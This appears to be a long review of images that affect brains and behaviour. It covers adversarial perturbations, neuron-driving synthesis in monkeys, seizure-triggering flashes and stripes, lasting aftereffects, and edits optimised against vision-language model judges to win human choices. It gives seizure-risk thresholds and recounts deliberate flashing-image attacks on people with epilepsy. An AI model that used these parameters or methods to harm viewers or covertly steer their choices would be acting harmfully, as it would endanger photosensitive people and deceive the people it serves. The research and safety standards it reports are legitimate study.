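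Reznik and colleagues also used simulations to check that the choice of images had not forced every network to score about 50%. When simulated participants followed one network's probabilities and disagreed with each other by a realistic amount, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

The 17 other robust networks averaged 67.3%, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. They did better than the two targeted networks because the search had looked for images that exploited those two networks' peculiarities, which the others shared only in part. Similarly, other networks often fail to recognise one network's metamers. The 67.3% average is a fairer guide to how a robust network handles unfamiliar images, while the targeted networks' lower figure shows how badly one can fail when someone searches for its mistakes. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary photographs, on which networks and people mostly agree.

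The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), by contrast, reports that nine robust networks were highly consistent with one another but diverged from recordings of monkey visual cortex. The two results are compatible because Reznik and colleagues deliberately chose images on which robust networks disagree. Both are evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes networks converge on human vision.

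Among the 17 networks, those that resisted attacks better did not match people better. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural photographs, in this case within 4 levels per value. It does not directly determine where the network separates lions from race cars in pictures far from any photograph.

Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations also went far beyond the training budget, with a norm of 30 compared with 3 in training, yet they worked on people. Their success required less agreement between the network and people, because a perturbation only has to make a picture look enough like a crab for people to choose "crab" over eight other animals. A network can respond to the features that make a picture look more like a crab and still differ from people on when a picture that also resembles something else counts as a crab.

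Golan and colleagues found that the networks that best predicted human answers model what images of each class look like, instead of only learning to separate the classes. Their tests used digits and tiny photographs, and Reznik and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether this advantage holds for ImageNet's larger, more varied images.

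## Driving chosen neurons in the visual cortex with altered images

Researchers can alter a photograph so that chosen neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire much more than usual, while other neurons recorded at the same time change less. The most precise experiments, from 2025, used changes that the researchers could hardly see. They measured only neural activity, so nobody knows whether the monkeys saw anything different.

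The neurons belong to the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, the primary visual cortex, through areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces or hands. An electrode there usually picks up signals from several neurons at once, so most results are for recording sites rather than single cells.

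### Recording, fitting and altering

A typical experiment is a closed loop:

1. A monkey keeps its eyes on a dot while photographs appear for about a tenth of a second each. Implanted electrodes count the spikes, or electrical pulses, at each site.
2. The researchers take a network that has already learned to classify photographs and fit weights that convert its internal responses into a predicted firing rate for each site.
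3. A program follows the gradient from the predicted rates back to the pixels, and changes a new image until the prediction approaches the chosen goal.
4. The same monkey sees the original and altered images, and the researchers compare the measured responses with the predictions.

The fitted network is a surrogate model, like the classifiers in the experiments on people, but here the researchers have tuned it to one brain. They can also improve it by repeating the loop. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built their model of V4 by alternating between recording and training.

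Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a fitted network to drive V4 sites above their naturally occurring firing rates. They also tried to activate one site strongly while keeping the others quiet, with some success, though they called the method "not yet perfect".

In the same year, Carlos Ponce and colleagues used a neuron's responses to guide the search for images directly, without fitting a model. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes the technique. An image generator turns lists of numbers into pictures, the monkey views them, and a genetic algorithm keeps and recombines the lists whose pictures made the neuron fire most. This avoids the errors of a fitted model, but without a gradient to follow, every improvement depends on showing the monkey more pictures.

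Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds across the Visual*, have since used the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and the back part of IT to guide image generators in this way. One neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, as they point out, so a strong response doesn't identify what the animal is looking at.

### Faces altered towards another species

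In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) connected neurons to perception by showing the same altered pictures to two monkeys and to people. They tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces look like human ones, and patches of noise look like human faces.

In one method, the researchers used a network fitted to 22 neurons from the face-selective patches of one monkey's IT cortex, and altered each picture until the predicted pattern of activity resembled the one produced by the target category. In other methods, they blended the picture with one from the target category or used CycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of picture into another. For comparison, they also blurred pictures, scrambled them, added noise to them, and applied the computed changes upside down.

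To judge the monkeys' responses, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of picture a monkey was viewing from its neurons' activity alone. The classifier was about 98% accurate for unaltered pictures of human and monkey faces. People had at least a second to look and up to four seconds to answer. The table shows how often the largest changes to the pictures produced the target category.

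| Alteration | Neurons, best method | Neurons, best control | People, best method | People, best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 16% | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | Also high | 77% | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 16% | 94% | 18% |

The neural evidence is convincing only for noise. In the first row, the upside-down control did about as well as the real alteration. In the second, so many control pictures counted as human faces that Yuan and colleagues declined to interpret the result. The difference between the alterations and the controls is much clearer in people's answers.

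The model fitted to neurons worked best on people for turning human faces into monkey faces, and did significantly better than blending. A model of one monkey's brain had therefore captured something that also matters to human viewers. For the other two alterations, simple blending worked best.

The largest of these changes had a root-mean-square size of about 28 levels out of 255, or an L2 norm of about 43 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, object that with a norm above 20, anyone can change what people see without a model of the brain, by pasting part of the target object into the picture.

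Yuan and colleagues also measured how much an image had to change for the attack to succeed half the time. Making a human face look like a monkey face took a root-mean-square change of about 27 levels for people and 1.4 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Perturbations computed against that ensemble hardly affected the monkeys' neurons or the people.

### Single sites respond to tiny changes

Guo and colleagues studied much smaller perturbations, with norms from 1 to 10. They defined the sensitivity of site i to an image x as the largest change in its response r that a perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause:

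sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ < ε of | rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ) |

They averaged this over many images and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the site's response by as much as its responses to ordinary photographs typically vary.

The researchers ran the loop for six days on 21 IT sites. Each night they retrained the model on that day's responses and computed new attacks. Between the second and sixth days, the measured effect of perturbations with a norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold, which shows how much an attack depends on a good model of its target.

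The size of a change in firing is never negative, so random variation could easily be mistaken for sensitivity. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise, which makes their estimate cautious.

Every site responded to the perturbations. On average, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true difference from the robust networks may be larger, because the attacks on those networks used exact gradients while the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model.

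The perturbations could reverse a site's preferences. The researchers altered pictures from each site's least preferred category, which for one site was dogs. At an average norm of 4, the altered pictures produced as much firing as pictures from the site's most preferred category. At a norm of 10, they produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, though they usually didn't look like that category.

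A perturbation of norm 1 is a smaller change than turning one black pixel white, which has a norm of 1.73. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images for 100 milliseconds each and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations of norm 1, participants were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention. They might have noticed more differences if they had seen the images for longer.

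Neurons deep in the visual system respond to changes this small, yet people rarely change their answers, which is puzzling. In the 2023 experiments with nine animals, for instance, people seldom chose the target animal at norms below 9. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, and that nobody has yet found the right perturbations. Alternatively, the brain may combine signals from many neurons in a way that corrects errors at individual sites.

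### Raising some sites while sparing others

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, set themselves a harder goal. They tried to shift the activity of several IT sites in a chosen pattern while preserving the rest of their normal response to the photograph. They measured success with two numbers:

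intended effect = Δ · û

side effect = ‖ Δ − (Δ · û)û ‖ / √(n − 1)

Here Δ lists the changes in response at n sites, and û is the chosen pattern, scaled to a length of 1. Changes are measured in standard deviations of the responses to ordinary photographs, and about four standard deviations cover a site's usual range. Suppose the goal is to raise the response at only the first of seven sites. If that response rises by 4 and each of the others changes by 0.5, the intended effect is 4 and the side effect is 0.5.

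On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight, the researchers fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs. The program took about 5,000 small steps per image, increasing the intended effect and heavily penalizing any predicted side effect above a limit of between 0.1 and 0.5. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs, usually about 40 times each.

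The team ran six of these experiments in three macaques. In the leading example, they recorded seven sites and tried to raise one at a time, using 50 photographs:

| Target site | Average rise, in standard deviations | Spikes per second, original photographs | Average spikes per second, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

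The first site's average was far above anything the original photographs produced. The third site's average was near the top of its normal range. The other sites usually changed very little.

Four further experiments tried to produce patterns of activity across ten sites, such as raising three of them equally. The average intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the side effect. This average probably overstates how well the method works, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten patterns were the ones the model had predicted would be easiest to produce.

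The formula for the side effect also divides by √(n − 1). This makes results from groups of different sizes comparable, but it gives only a typical shift for each unintended direction. With ten sites there are nine such directions, so the full unintended shift is three times the reported figure, or roughly 3 standard deviations. That is slightly more than the intended shift of 2.7.

The unintended shifts went in different directions for different photographs, so they partly cancelled out when averaged, leaving the intended effect 4.9 times as large as the side effect. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that later brain areas might benefit from this cancellation if they combine signals over a second or two, but they did not record from those areas.

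### Why the model promised too much

For the patterns in its sample, the model predicted average effects of about 4 to 10 standard deviations, and smaller side effects than the researchers measured. It was better at ranking the patterns from easy to hard than at predicting the size of the effects. Its errors may arise because its basic design is wrong, or because individual monkeys differ in ways that no single network captures.

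Errors in fitting may matter just as much. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the monkey with units from the same network, so the model's basic design was exactly right. Even when they fitted the model with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted.

Timing could be another problem. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes recordings in which face-selective cells in macaques respond to any object at first, then quickly switch to faces alone. The model used by Gaziv and colleagues predicts only each site's average rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appears, so it cannot represent a switch within that period.

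The measured side effects also cover only the recorded sites. Macaque IT contains about 10 million neurons, and each experiment controlled between six and ten sites. The calculation did not limit changes elsewhere, so the altered photographs may have strongly affected many unrecorded neurons.

### A simulated glance around a scene

People and monkeys normally move their eyes several times a second, so they see a new image with each glance. To imitate this, Gaziv and colleagues took 12 photographs with a smartphone and cut eight pieces from each, one for each glance. The monkey saw each piece for about 180 milliseconds, with 20-millisecond gaps.

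As a demonstration, the researchers tried to write the letters "MIT" in neural activity. They divided the logo into 11 columns and treated each column as a pattern across six sites. The monkey saw a separately altered sequence for each column. When they placed the average responses side by side, the letters were recognisable. The intended effect averaged 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions.

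The monkey still had to keep its eyes on a central dot, and the program had altered every piece in advance. If the monkey could move its eyes freely, a system would need to predict what the animal would look at next and compute the change before the image reached its eyes.

It could not avoid this by adding the same faint pattern to everything. If a site responded linearly, with weights w, a fixed perturbation would have the same effect on every image:

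w · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) respond nonlinearly, so the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the picture. In a linear model, the effect would be the same for any original image x. For example, darkening an edge may complete a shape in one photograph but break up a shape in another.

Gaziv and colleagues explored this with one of their fitted models by computing perturbations for 50 photographs together and penalizing differences between them. As the penalty made the perturbations more alike, the predicted effect fell to zero. Seven standard Photoshop effects also had little predicted effect on the chosen patterns. The researchers did not test either prediction on a monkey. Both predictions concern precise control of chosen sites, so a fixed overlay could still change neural activity in less specific ways.

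### Robust networks control neurons better

Two networks can predict neurons' responses to ordinary photographs equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to control those neurons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using recordings from the face patches of two macaques.

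They fitted both networks to responses to 800 photographs. They then used each network to alter ten other photographs to produce 11 levels of predicted activity, from below the original response to above it. The next day, they measured how closely the firing at five sites followed the intended levels. In the first monkey, the average correlation was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

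In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) summarises a larger comparison of ten networks, with recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques. All the networks except the older AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently good at controlling neurons. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince's group as further evidence for this advantage, but caution that controlling neurons, like swaying people's answers, requires only a partial match between the network and the brain.

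In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can predict neurons' responses well but control them poorly. Fine detail varies much less than coarse structure across natural photographs, so a model can give fine detail badly wrong weights and still predict responses to those photographs well.

In an invented example, a neuron's response depends only on a coarse feature, with a weight of 1. Across photographs, this feature has a standard deviation of 10, while a fine feature has one of 0.1. The fitted model gives the coarse feature a weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine feature a weight of 5. On photographs, this adds an error with a standard deviation of only 0.5 to responses with a standard deviation of 10.

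To control the neuron, the program moves the image in the direction of the weights, which mostly adds fine detail. A step of length 1 raises the predicted response by √26, or about 5.1, but the real response by only about 0.2. This fits the finding that networks that control neurons poorly tend to add fine patterns to the image. It also explains why some of these networks can still predict which images from a better network will work, since those images contain little of the misleading detail.

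### Large changes that leave the response alone

Like networks, neurons in the brain are insensitive to some large changes to an image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* describes earlier searches for such changes in animals. In the mouse visual cortex, researchers used fitted models to find images whose pixels differed as much as possible but that all strongly activated the same neuron. Similar models of neurons in macaque V1 recovered types of tolerance already known to physiologists.

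*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* tested its search only on networks, but the method needs no fitted model and would suit recordings from animals. The search still worked when it had access to only a small fraction of the units at the relevant stage, much as an electrode array records from only a few neurons. Making the images differ in their pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while making them differ at middle and late stages of the network mostly changed texture and pose.

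Gaziv and colleagues propose a related kind of tolerance to explain why their altered photographs looked almost unchanged. Many patterns of activity in IT might correspond to practically the same percept. This is only a possibility, because they judged visibility by looking at the pictures and did not measure what people or monkeys perceived.

### From monkeys to people

Researchers have suggested medical uses for this kind of control. In Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan hoped that images might one day help treat mood disorders by driving neurons involved in emotion. Gaziv and colleagues imagine delivering subtle changes through augmented-reality glasses. The 2025 experiments did not record from areas that process emotion or test any change in behaviour.

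In people, researchers have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of activity in large groups of neurons. *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, a collection of Vision Sciences Society conference abstracts from May 2026, describes a test of BrainDiVE. This system uses a model of fMRI responses to steer a diffusion model towards pictures that should activate a chosen brain region.

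The researchers showed the pictures to 12 new participants. The targeted regions responded strongly and distinguished between categories more sharply than with natural images. Unlike the closed-loop experiments on monkeys, the method did not require a model fitted to each viewer. But the goal was much easier, since a region that prefers faces will respond to almost any clear picture of a face. The experiment used entirely new, plainly visible images, so it did not test whether a faint change to an existing photograph could have a similar effect on a person's brain.

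## Effects of images beyond recognition, from seizures to altered judgments

Images can affect people in ways that have little to do with what they recognise. Flashing pictures cause seizures in a small minority of viewers, coloured stripes can change how other stripes look for weeks afterwards, and edited photographs can change which hotel someone picks. Seizures and colour aftereffects depend on general properties of the visual system, so designing an image that causes them takes only a few measurements, such as flash rate and stripe width. To shift a particular judgment, such as how trustworthy a face looks, researchers have usually needed data on how people judge many other images.

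### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, about 4.6 million households in Japan watched an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with red and blue flashes. The colours alternated every frame at 24 frames a second, so each flashed 12 times a second, for about four seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, nearly all of middle-school or high-school age. Hospitals admitted 208 and kept two for more than two weeks.

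That is about one ambulance trip for every 6,700 households, so there were many victims mainly because the audience was so large. About 12,000 other children reported milder symptoms, which looked more like mass hysteria than seizures. Many victims had no reason to think they were at risk. Of 103 patients researchers followed for three years, only 25 had had a seizure before the broadcast.

The colours probably made it worse. The review *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* summarises 1998 research suggesting that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that even dim, deep red flicker can reveal. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visually sensitive seizures* that later work found two separate triggers, long-wavelength red light and bright light of any colour. Filters aimed at only one trigger prevented the abnormal brain response in about half of the test cases, while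 filters aimed at both prevented it in 90%.

### Which flashes and stripes are dangerous

Photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashes or patterns provoke seizures, affects roughly 1 in 4,000 people. It is most common in adolescents and about twice as common in females as in males. A larger group responds to flashes with abnormal brain activity that shows up on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. In one study, 8.3% of 743 healthy children without epilepsy had this response.

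In 2005 a panel convened by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity, listed the properties that make an image risky. Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-provoked seizures*, have since updated the advice for designers. The table combines the two:

| Property | Flashes | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Over 20 candelas per square metre | Over 50 candelas per square metre |
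| Rate or spacing | 3 to 60 a second, especially 10 to 20 | About 1 to 8 cycles per degree of visual angle |
| Extent | At least 10% of the visual field | At least five stripes if they oscillate, eight if they drift |
| Duration | At least half a second | More than half a second |

Computer screens commonly show white at 200 candelas per square metre or more, so they easily exceed both brightness limits. According to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, seizures are most likely when the stripes are even and repeat at close to 3 cycles per degree. On a screen 60 cm away, that is one light and one dark stripe every 3.5 mm. The same patterns can provoke migraine.

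A still picture can also trigger seizures. In a 1953 case, a boy had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie.

Three cycles per degree is close to the four cycles per degree at which people see faint patterns best, which is probably not a coincidence. Natural scenes spread their contrast over many spatial frequencies and rates of change, but dangerous images concentrate it at those to which the visual system is most sensitive. These images cause discomfort and a large response in the visual cortex even in healthy people. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, the visual cortex is also overexcitable.

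Fisher and colleagues argue that neurons must fire in synchrony, as well as respond strongly, to trigger abnormal activity. This activity seems to begin when the synchronised firing covers more than a critical area of cortex, which differs from person to person. This would explain why sitting further from the screen helps, since the picture then takes up less of the visual field.

Viewers can normally see the flashes or stripes that trigger a seizure, but being aware of them does not prevent it. The trigger can sometimes be subtle. In a study of 163 people with a history of light-induced seizures, 59% had abnormal EEG discharges with a television that refreshed 50 times a second, and 29% with one that refreshed 100 times a second. Another study found that people were slower at a motor task while flashes were producing abnormal EEG activity, so some episodes that look harmless may be minor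 seizures.

### Limits on flashing and a criminal offence

British broadcasting guidelines limit bright or red flashes to three a second if they fill more than a quarter of the screen. After the *Pokémon* broadcast, Japan adopted a limit of three a second for images containing red and five for others, and capped flashing at two seconds. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, also allow at most three flashes in any one second, unless the flashes are small or faint enough.

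The limit of three flashes a second is low because people's sensitivity varies. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* reports that most patients are sensitive to between 10 and 30 flashes a second, but some react to anything from 2 to 60, so the rules reduce the risk without removing it. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the rules protect at least two-thirds of susceptible people, and a Japanese study suggesting that fewer people had a first seizure while watching television after the guidelines were introduced.

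Because the dangerous properties are easy to measure, software can check for them before anyone watches. One program for streaming video looks for brightness changes of at least 10% that occur three or more times a second and cover more than a tenth of the visual field. TikTok warns people who upload risky sequences and lets viewers skip them.

Some people have used flashing images to target people with epilepsy. Fortune (2017) reported on a man accused of tweeting a flashing animation at Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist with epilepsy, who said it caused an eight-minute seizure. The man had allegedly told friends he hoped it would cause a seizure. Others had placed flashing animations on an epilepsy support website as early as 2008.

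In Britain, trolls sent flashing images to the Epilepsy Society's social media profile while Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the charity. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Zach was unharmed but others reported seizures. The resulting campaign led to "Zach's law", section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024.

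The law makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically, intending to harm someone with epilepsy. The sender must believe that a person they know or suspect to have epilepsy might see the images, or it must be reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will. Showing the images to such a person on a device, with the same intent, is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

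The law covers any images that carry a risk of seizure for someone with photosensitive epilepsy, without specifying a flash rate. The offence can be committed even if nobody has a seizure, because it depends on what the sender intended, and "harm" includes alarm and distress. The law applies whether the animation plays automatically or only after a click.

### A colour aftereffect that can last for weeks

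In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough had people look for a few minutes at a screen that alternated between vertical black and orange stripes and horizontal black and blue ones. Afterwards, vertical black and white stripes looked faintly blue-green, and horizontal ones faintly orange. When people tilted their heads by 90 degrees, the colours swapped.

An ordinary afterimage fades within about a minute and also appears on a blank wall. The McCollough effect appears only on stripes of suitable orientation and width, so a person can have it for days without noticing. To measure it, experimenters add real colour to black and white stripes until the participant says they look neutral.

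In the best-known study of how long the effect lasts, by Jones and Holding in 1975, people looked at the coloured stripes for 15 minutes. Some were not shown the black and white test stripes until 2,040 hours (about 85 days) later, and the tint was still measurable. It faded much faster in people who were tested repeatedly, so how long the effect lasts depends on what the viewer looks at afterwards.

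McCollough proposed that the coloured stripes tire out neurons that respond to one combination of colour and orientation. The effect does seem to arise early in the visual system, because people who view the coloured stripes with one eye generally do not see the tint with the other. But tired neurons should recover within minutes, whereas the tint can last for weeks and fades little during sleep or in darkness.

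A second explanation is conditioning. The orientation of the stripes would act like the bell in Pavlov's experiments with dogs. After enough pairings with a colour, the orientation alone would trigger the brain's compensation for that colour. Conditioning lasts a long time and weakens when the bell rings without food, just as the tint weakens when people look at colourless stripes. However, researchers who tried to attach the colours to other cues, such as printed words, got conflicting results.

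Dodwell and Humphrey suggested in 1990 that the effect corrects errors. In ordinary life, a line's orientation is unrelated to its colour. If all vertical lines suddenly look orange, the likeliest cause is a fault in the eye, so the visual system learns to subtract the orange. This fits the slow fading in darkness, where there is no evidence that the correction is wrong. The proposal mainly explains why the visual system would behave this way, rather than which neurons are responsible, so it is compatible with some form of learning.

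In 2006 Edward Vul and Donald MacLeod alternated the pairs of colours and stripes so quickly that people could not tell which colour belonged to which stripes, but the aftereffect still appeared. A pairing that participants could not report therefore changed what they saw later. The change was only a faint tint on stripes, and participants had to look at a flickering display to produce it.

### Pupils and the expanding hole

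The expanding hole is a still picture of a blurred black ellipse on a background of small dots. To most people, the black area seems to grow, as if they were moving into a tunnel. In *The Eye Pupil Adjusts to Illusorily Expanding Holes*, Laeng, Nabil and Kitaoka (2022) showed 50 people 26 versions in different colours for eight seconds each and measured their pupils. Participants rated how much each hole seemed to expand, from 0 (none) to 4 (a lot).

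Seven of the 50 participants gave average ratings below 1, so about 86% saw at least some expansion. For the coloured and white holes alone, ten people saw little or no expansion. Those who did not see the illusion moved their eyes about as often as those who did, and the study did not explain why only some people saw it.

The researchers compared pupil size for each image with pupil size for a pixel-scrambled version that had the same average brightness. Pupils were wider for black holes and narrower for coloured ones. They kept widening throughout the eight seconds that a black hole was on the screen. The statistical tests use standardised scores, so they show the direction of the change better than its size in millimetres.

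Most of this response may be due to the brightness of the hole rather than the illusion. People tend to look at the centre of an image, and the scrambled image has a lighter centre than the image with a black hole. Laeng and colleagues calculated that the hole's brightness explained about 64% of the pupil responses.

For the black holes, people's pupils widened slightly more when they reported more expansion. The rank correlation was 0.1, which means that if two observations differ on both measures, the one with more reported expansion also has more pupil widening about 55% of the time. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the effect was noticeably larger than the effect of looking at something dark. The study did not compare the holes with plain dark shapes that do not seem to expand, so its data do not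 support this claim.

Laeng and colleagues think the pupil is preparing for darkness. Signals from the eye take about a tenth of a second to reach conscious vision, and the brain may compensate by predicting what a moving observer is about to see. *Tunnel motion* provides some support, because people whose pupils responded more to a moving image of a dark tunnel also had stronger pupil responses to the still holes.

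But the widening of the pupils could instead cause the illusion. Mather and Cavanagh have proposed that widening pupils cause the apparent motion in Rotating Snakes, and this widening might also make a blurred hole seem to grow. Either way, viewers don't feel their pupils adjust, and the study did not test whether the adjustment affects anything else they do.

### First impressions and memorability

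There is no simple measurement, like flash rate, that tells a designer how to make a face look trustworthy. In 2022 Joshua Peterson and colleagues approached the problem with more than a million ratings. Participants rated about 1,000 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, including trustworthiness, intelligence and age. The image generator represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, x, and the researchers fitted weights w that predict the average rating:

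predicted rating = b + w · x

To make a face look more trustworthy, the program moves it in the direction of the weights:

x′ = x + s · w

Here b is a constant and s sets the strength of the change. The predicted rating rises by s times the squared length of w. To alter a real photograph, the program first looks for a list of numbers that reproduces it.

The model predicted ratings nearly as accurately as the agreement between human raters allowed. Earlier research had found that people can form such an impression in a tenth of a second, and that a longer look mainly makes them more confident in it. People often disagree about the same face, so a change that raises the average rating may not work on a particular viewer. The impressions are also poor evidence of whether the person is trustworthy.

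Altered faces tend to show visible differences, such as a happier expression. But someone who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with, so they cannot tell that a program added the smile they see.

GANalyze, which Lore Goetschalckx and colleagues published in 2019, applies a similar method to memorability. They used a network trained on memory tests with tens of thousands of photographs to predict how well people will remember an image. Their program then searched for a single direction in the image generator's input space that raised the predicted score for many kinds of images.

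The researchers tested the result by having people watch a stream of images and press a key whenever one repeated. People recognised repeats more often when the program had altered the images to make them more memorable. In those images, the main object was often larger and closer to the centre, and the scene was simpler, which a photographer could also achieve by stepping closer.

### Pictures edited to win choices

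In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures for vision-language models, which might one day shop or shortlist job applicants for someone, and then tested the pictures on people. They started with 100 pictures each of hotels, houses, products and job candidates. Google's Nano Banana image editor then changed these following written instructions that were supposed to keep the underlying item the same.

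The researchers' own method works like a tournament:

1. The editor makes two versions of a picture.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges them under three different sets of instructions. It sees each pair in both orders, and the program discards votes that change with the order.
3. The program rewrites the instructions for the losing version, using the judges' comments, and makes several new versions.
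4. The best of these takes the loser's place.
5. The process ends when the judges are about evenly split or after 30 rounds.

The researchers also adapted two existing methods. For the choice tests, they paired different items, such as an edited picture of one hotel with the original picture of another.

In the main human experiment, 64 people each made 30 choices between pairs of pictures, drawn from originals, versions edited once with a simple instruction, and optimised versions. Across all pairings, they chose the originals about 30% of the time and the optimised pictures 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the method. Nine vision-language models gave similar results: 22% to 34% for the originals and 65% to 76% for the optimised pictures.

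These figures mix two kinds of opponent. The paper's regression results also show how often people preferred an optimised picture to an original one:

| Pictures | Optimised picture beats an original | Typical visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | Velvet chairs, marble tables, plants, warm light, well-dressed guests |
| Houses | 76% | Sunset sky, lit windows, pools, new landscaping, no power lines |
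| Job candidates | 83% | Business suit, smile, office background, closer framing |
| Products | 66% | Furnished room instead of a plain background, plants, hands using the product |

These effects are much larger than the few percentage points by which faint perturbations shift people's category judgments, but the changes to the images are also far more obvious. Some changes, such as adding a pool to a house, would be good reasons to choose the item if they were real, and Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such additions could rationally affect a choice. A buyer can be fooled by a false picture of a pool without having any weakness in their vision.

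The researchers checked that people could still match the edited pictures to the originals. Two people judged each of 400 pairs, and both were wrong about only 11 pairs, nearly all of which showed job candidates.

The effect seems to come from the visible changes, at least for the models. When the researchers summarised the changes in a written list and gave it to the editor as a single instruction, the new pictures of hotels and houses did nearly as well as the optimised ones, and those of job candidates did slightly better. A pattern hidden in the pixels would be lost in a written list of changes to furniture and lighting. The general list worked less well for products, but separate lists for each type of product improved the results.

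Most of the effect on people did not need optimisation. A single request to make the picture more appealing raised the share of choices from about 30% to between 56% and 62%. Only one of the three methods, an adaptation of an existing technique called Feedback Descent, added a statistically significant gain to this, from 56% to 68%. The image editor had evidently already learned what attractive hotels and employable people are supposed to look like, so the user needed no data about viewers.

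People did not share the models' finer preferences. When the final pictures from the three methods competed, the models picked those from the tournament 54% to 77% of the time and those from the weakest method only 13% to 31%. Another 50 people chose the three methods' pictures 52%, 51% and 48% of the time, with no significant differences. The experiment was too small to detect slight preferences, but a preference as strong as the models' would have been obvious.

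Cherep and colleagues also tried a defence in which an AI system evens out lighting, background and other irrelevant differences between the pictures before anyone chooses. After three rounds, another 40 people preferred the optimised pictures only 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of picture. The defence worked partly by adding some of the same attractive features to the original pictures.

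## Whether image generators could produce hidden perceptual effects

The edits that made people more likely to choose the pictured hotels and job candidates were visible to anyone. A more worrying but speculative possibility is that image generators could influence people in ways they do not notice or cannot trace to the image. No published experiment appears to have demonstrated this.

Someone could deliberately use an image generator to produce hidden perceptual effects, for example by having it draw an ordinary-looking portrait of a politician while a second program adjusts the picture to provoke a chosen reaction. The effects could also arise by accident. Developers train generators on people's ratings, and some companies train them on clicks. If some images get higher ratings or more clicks by exploiting a quirk of human vision, training will favour them even though nobody intended this.

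Fiction writers imagined images with hidden effects on viewers before scientists studied them, and the imagined effects were far stronger than those in the early research. In David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), a stencilled picture kills people who look at it. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), a screen of what looks like static destroys the minds of hackers.

### Why some researchers worry

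Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial images could sway people who saw them for an instant. They suggested that someone might affect an election by altering a photograph of a politician to make the person seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues were more cautious. Their results suggest that an attack might make a politician look slightly more like a cat or a dog, but they left open whether one could change how trustworthy the politician seems.

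The main concern is that a program can compute the changes for any number of pictures, and an effect that is weak on each viewer can still be reliable across a population. Such effects have been compared with priming, in which something a person sees or hears affects a later judgment without the person knowing. Priming is an unreliable precedent, because several of its best-known findings have failed to replicate.

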